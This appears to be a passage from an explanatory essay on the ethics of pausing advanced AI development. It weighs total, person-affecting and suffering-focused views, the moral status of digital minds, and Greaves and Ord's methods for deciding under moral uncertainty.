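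One reply is that nobody is worse off if these minds never exist. That follows from Narveson's view, though people would still have duties to any digital minds they created. Another reply is that such minds might leave no room for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This would achieve nearly everything the total view recommends and could still make humans enormously rich, provided the digital minds kept to the agreement.

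A plateau might not completely avoid the question of whether AI lives count. If the systems of 2026 already have experiences that matter, a plateau would keep them running, in growing numbers, for decades. It would also give researchers time to find out whether they do before anyone built trillions of more capable systems.

### If suffering matters most

People with suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. For some it is the only goal, while others also care about happiness but give it less weight. In "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering" (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor warn of futures with vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. For example, a cruel ruler could torture digital minds, or a company could run billions of suffering workers because they were cheap.

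How likely a bad future has to be before a plateau is better depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose a miserable life is k times as bad as a happy life is good. The good and bad lives in a future then cancel out when the share of miserable lives is 1/(1 + k). That share is 50% if the two count equally, about 9% if misery counts ten times as much, and about 1% if it counts a hundred times as much. Above that share, a longer future is worse, and a permanent plateau prevents most of the harm.

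Optimists reply that people want happiness and have little reason to create suffering on purpose. This is fairly reassuring about deliberate cruelty, but less so about suffering as a by-product. Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, yet farms keep billions of them in poor conditions. But superintelligence could also reduce suffering that a plateau would leave in place. Bostrom mentions that an advanced civilisation could help animals in the wild.

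The harder objection is that if preventing suffering is all that matters, everyone dying painlessly would be better than either a plateau or a future in which advanced AI goes well. Nearly everyone finds that unacceptable. Most suffering-focused writers avoid this conclusion by also giving weight to other things, such as rights, consent and people's wish to go on living. For them, a plateau is attractive because it could avoid the worst futures without killing anyone.

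### Choosing when no view is certain

Most people are unsure which of these views is right, so they need a way to decide under moral uncertainty. One option is to follow whichever view seems most likely. Greaves and Ord object that someone who divides their confidence among many views, with only 10% in the most likely one, might choose something they are 90% sure is much worse than the alternative.

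For each option, Greaves and Ord prefer to multiply its value on each view by the probability that the view is correct, and then add the results. This gives more influence to views on which more is at stake. It also requires a common scale for comparing values across views. The simplest way to set one is to treat a year of a living person's life as equally valuable on every view that counts it. Another is to rescale each view's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is always the same size.

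Suppose someone is 60% confident that only people alive today count and 40% confident in the total view. The table shows each method applied to two choices from the example.

| Method | Modest case, 30% risk: permanent plateau or attempt | Ambitious case, 10% risk: attempt now, wait thirty years or never attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the most likely view | Plateau | Attempt now |
| Add up value, with a year of life worth the same on both views | Attempt | Wait |
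| Add up value, with equal gaps between best and worst | Plateau | Attempt now |

In the first choice, the plateau gives living people three more years each, while on the total view the attempt adds about 699,000 years of history. If a year of life counts the same on both views, anyone who gives the total view more than about a 1 in 230,000 chance of being right should make the attempt. If the gap between the two options is instead treated as equally large on both views, the better option is the one favoured by the more probable view. In the second choice, equal gaps would favour waiting only if the total view had a probability of about 89% or more.

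Greaves and Ord call it "overpowering" when an unlikely view wins because of how much is at stake. They accept that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method. An obvious way to cheat the method would be to invent a theory on which everything matters a million times more, so Greaves and Ord suggest giving such "hysterical" theories very little probability.

The total view doesn't always outweigh other theories. Greaves and Ord point out that another theory can counterbalance it if, on that theory, the harm from a larger future also grows without limit. This is true of some suffering-focused views. If someone takes both the total view and such a view seriously and expects vast numbers of digital minds, the choice depends mostly on whether those minds would be happy, and the interests of people alive today hardly affect it.

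In the "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentions, each view would instead have delegates who could bargain. A shorter plateau might suit both sides in the ambitious case. If the risk starts at 10% and falls at the same rate as before, living people lose about 35 years of life on average by waiting five years, compared with about 240 by waiting thirty. The shorter wait causes roughly 15% of the loss but provides almost 30% of the gain on the total view. Delegates for people alive today might accept it if they could be sure the plateau would end on time.
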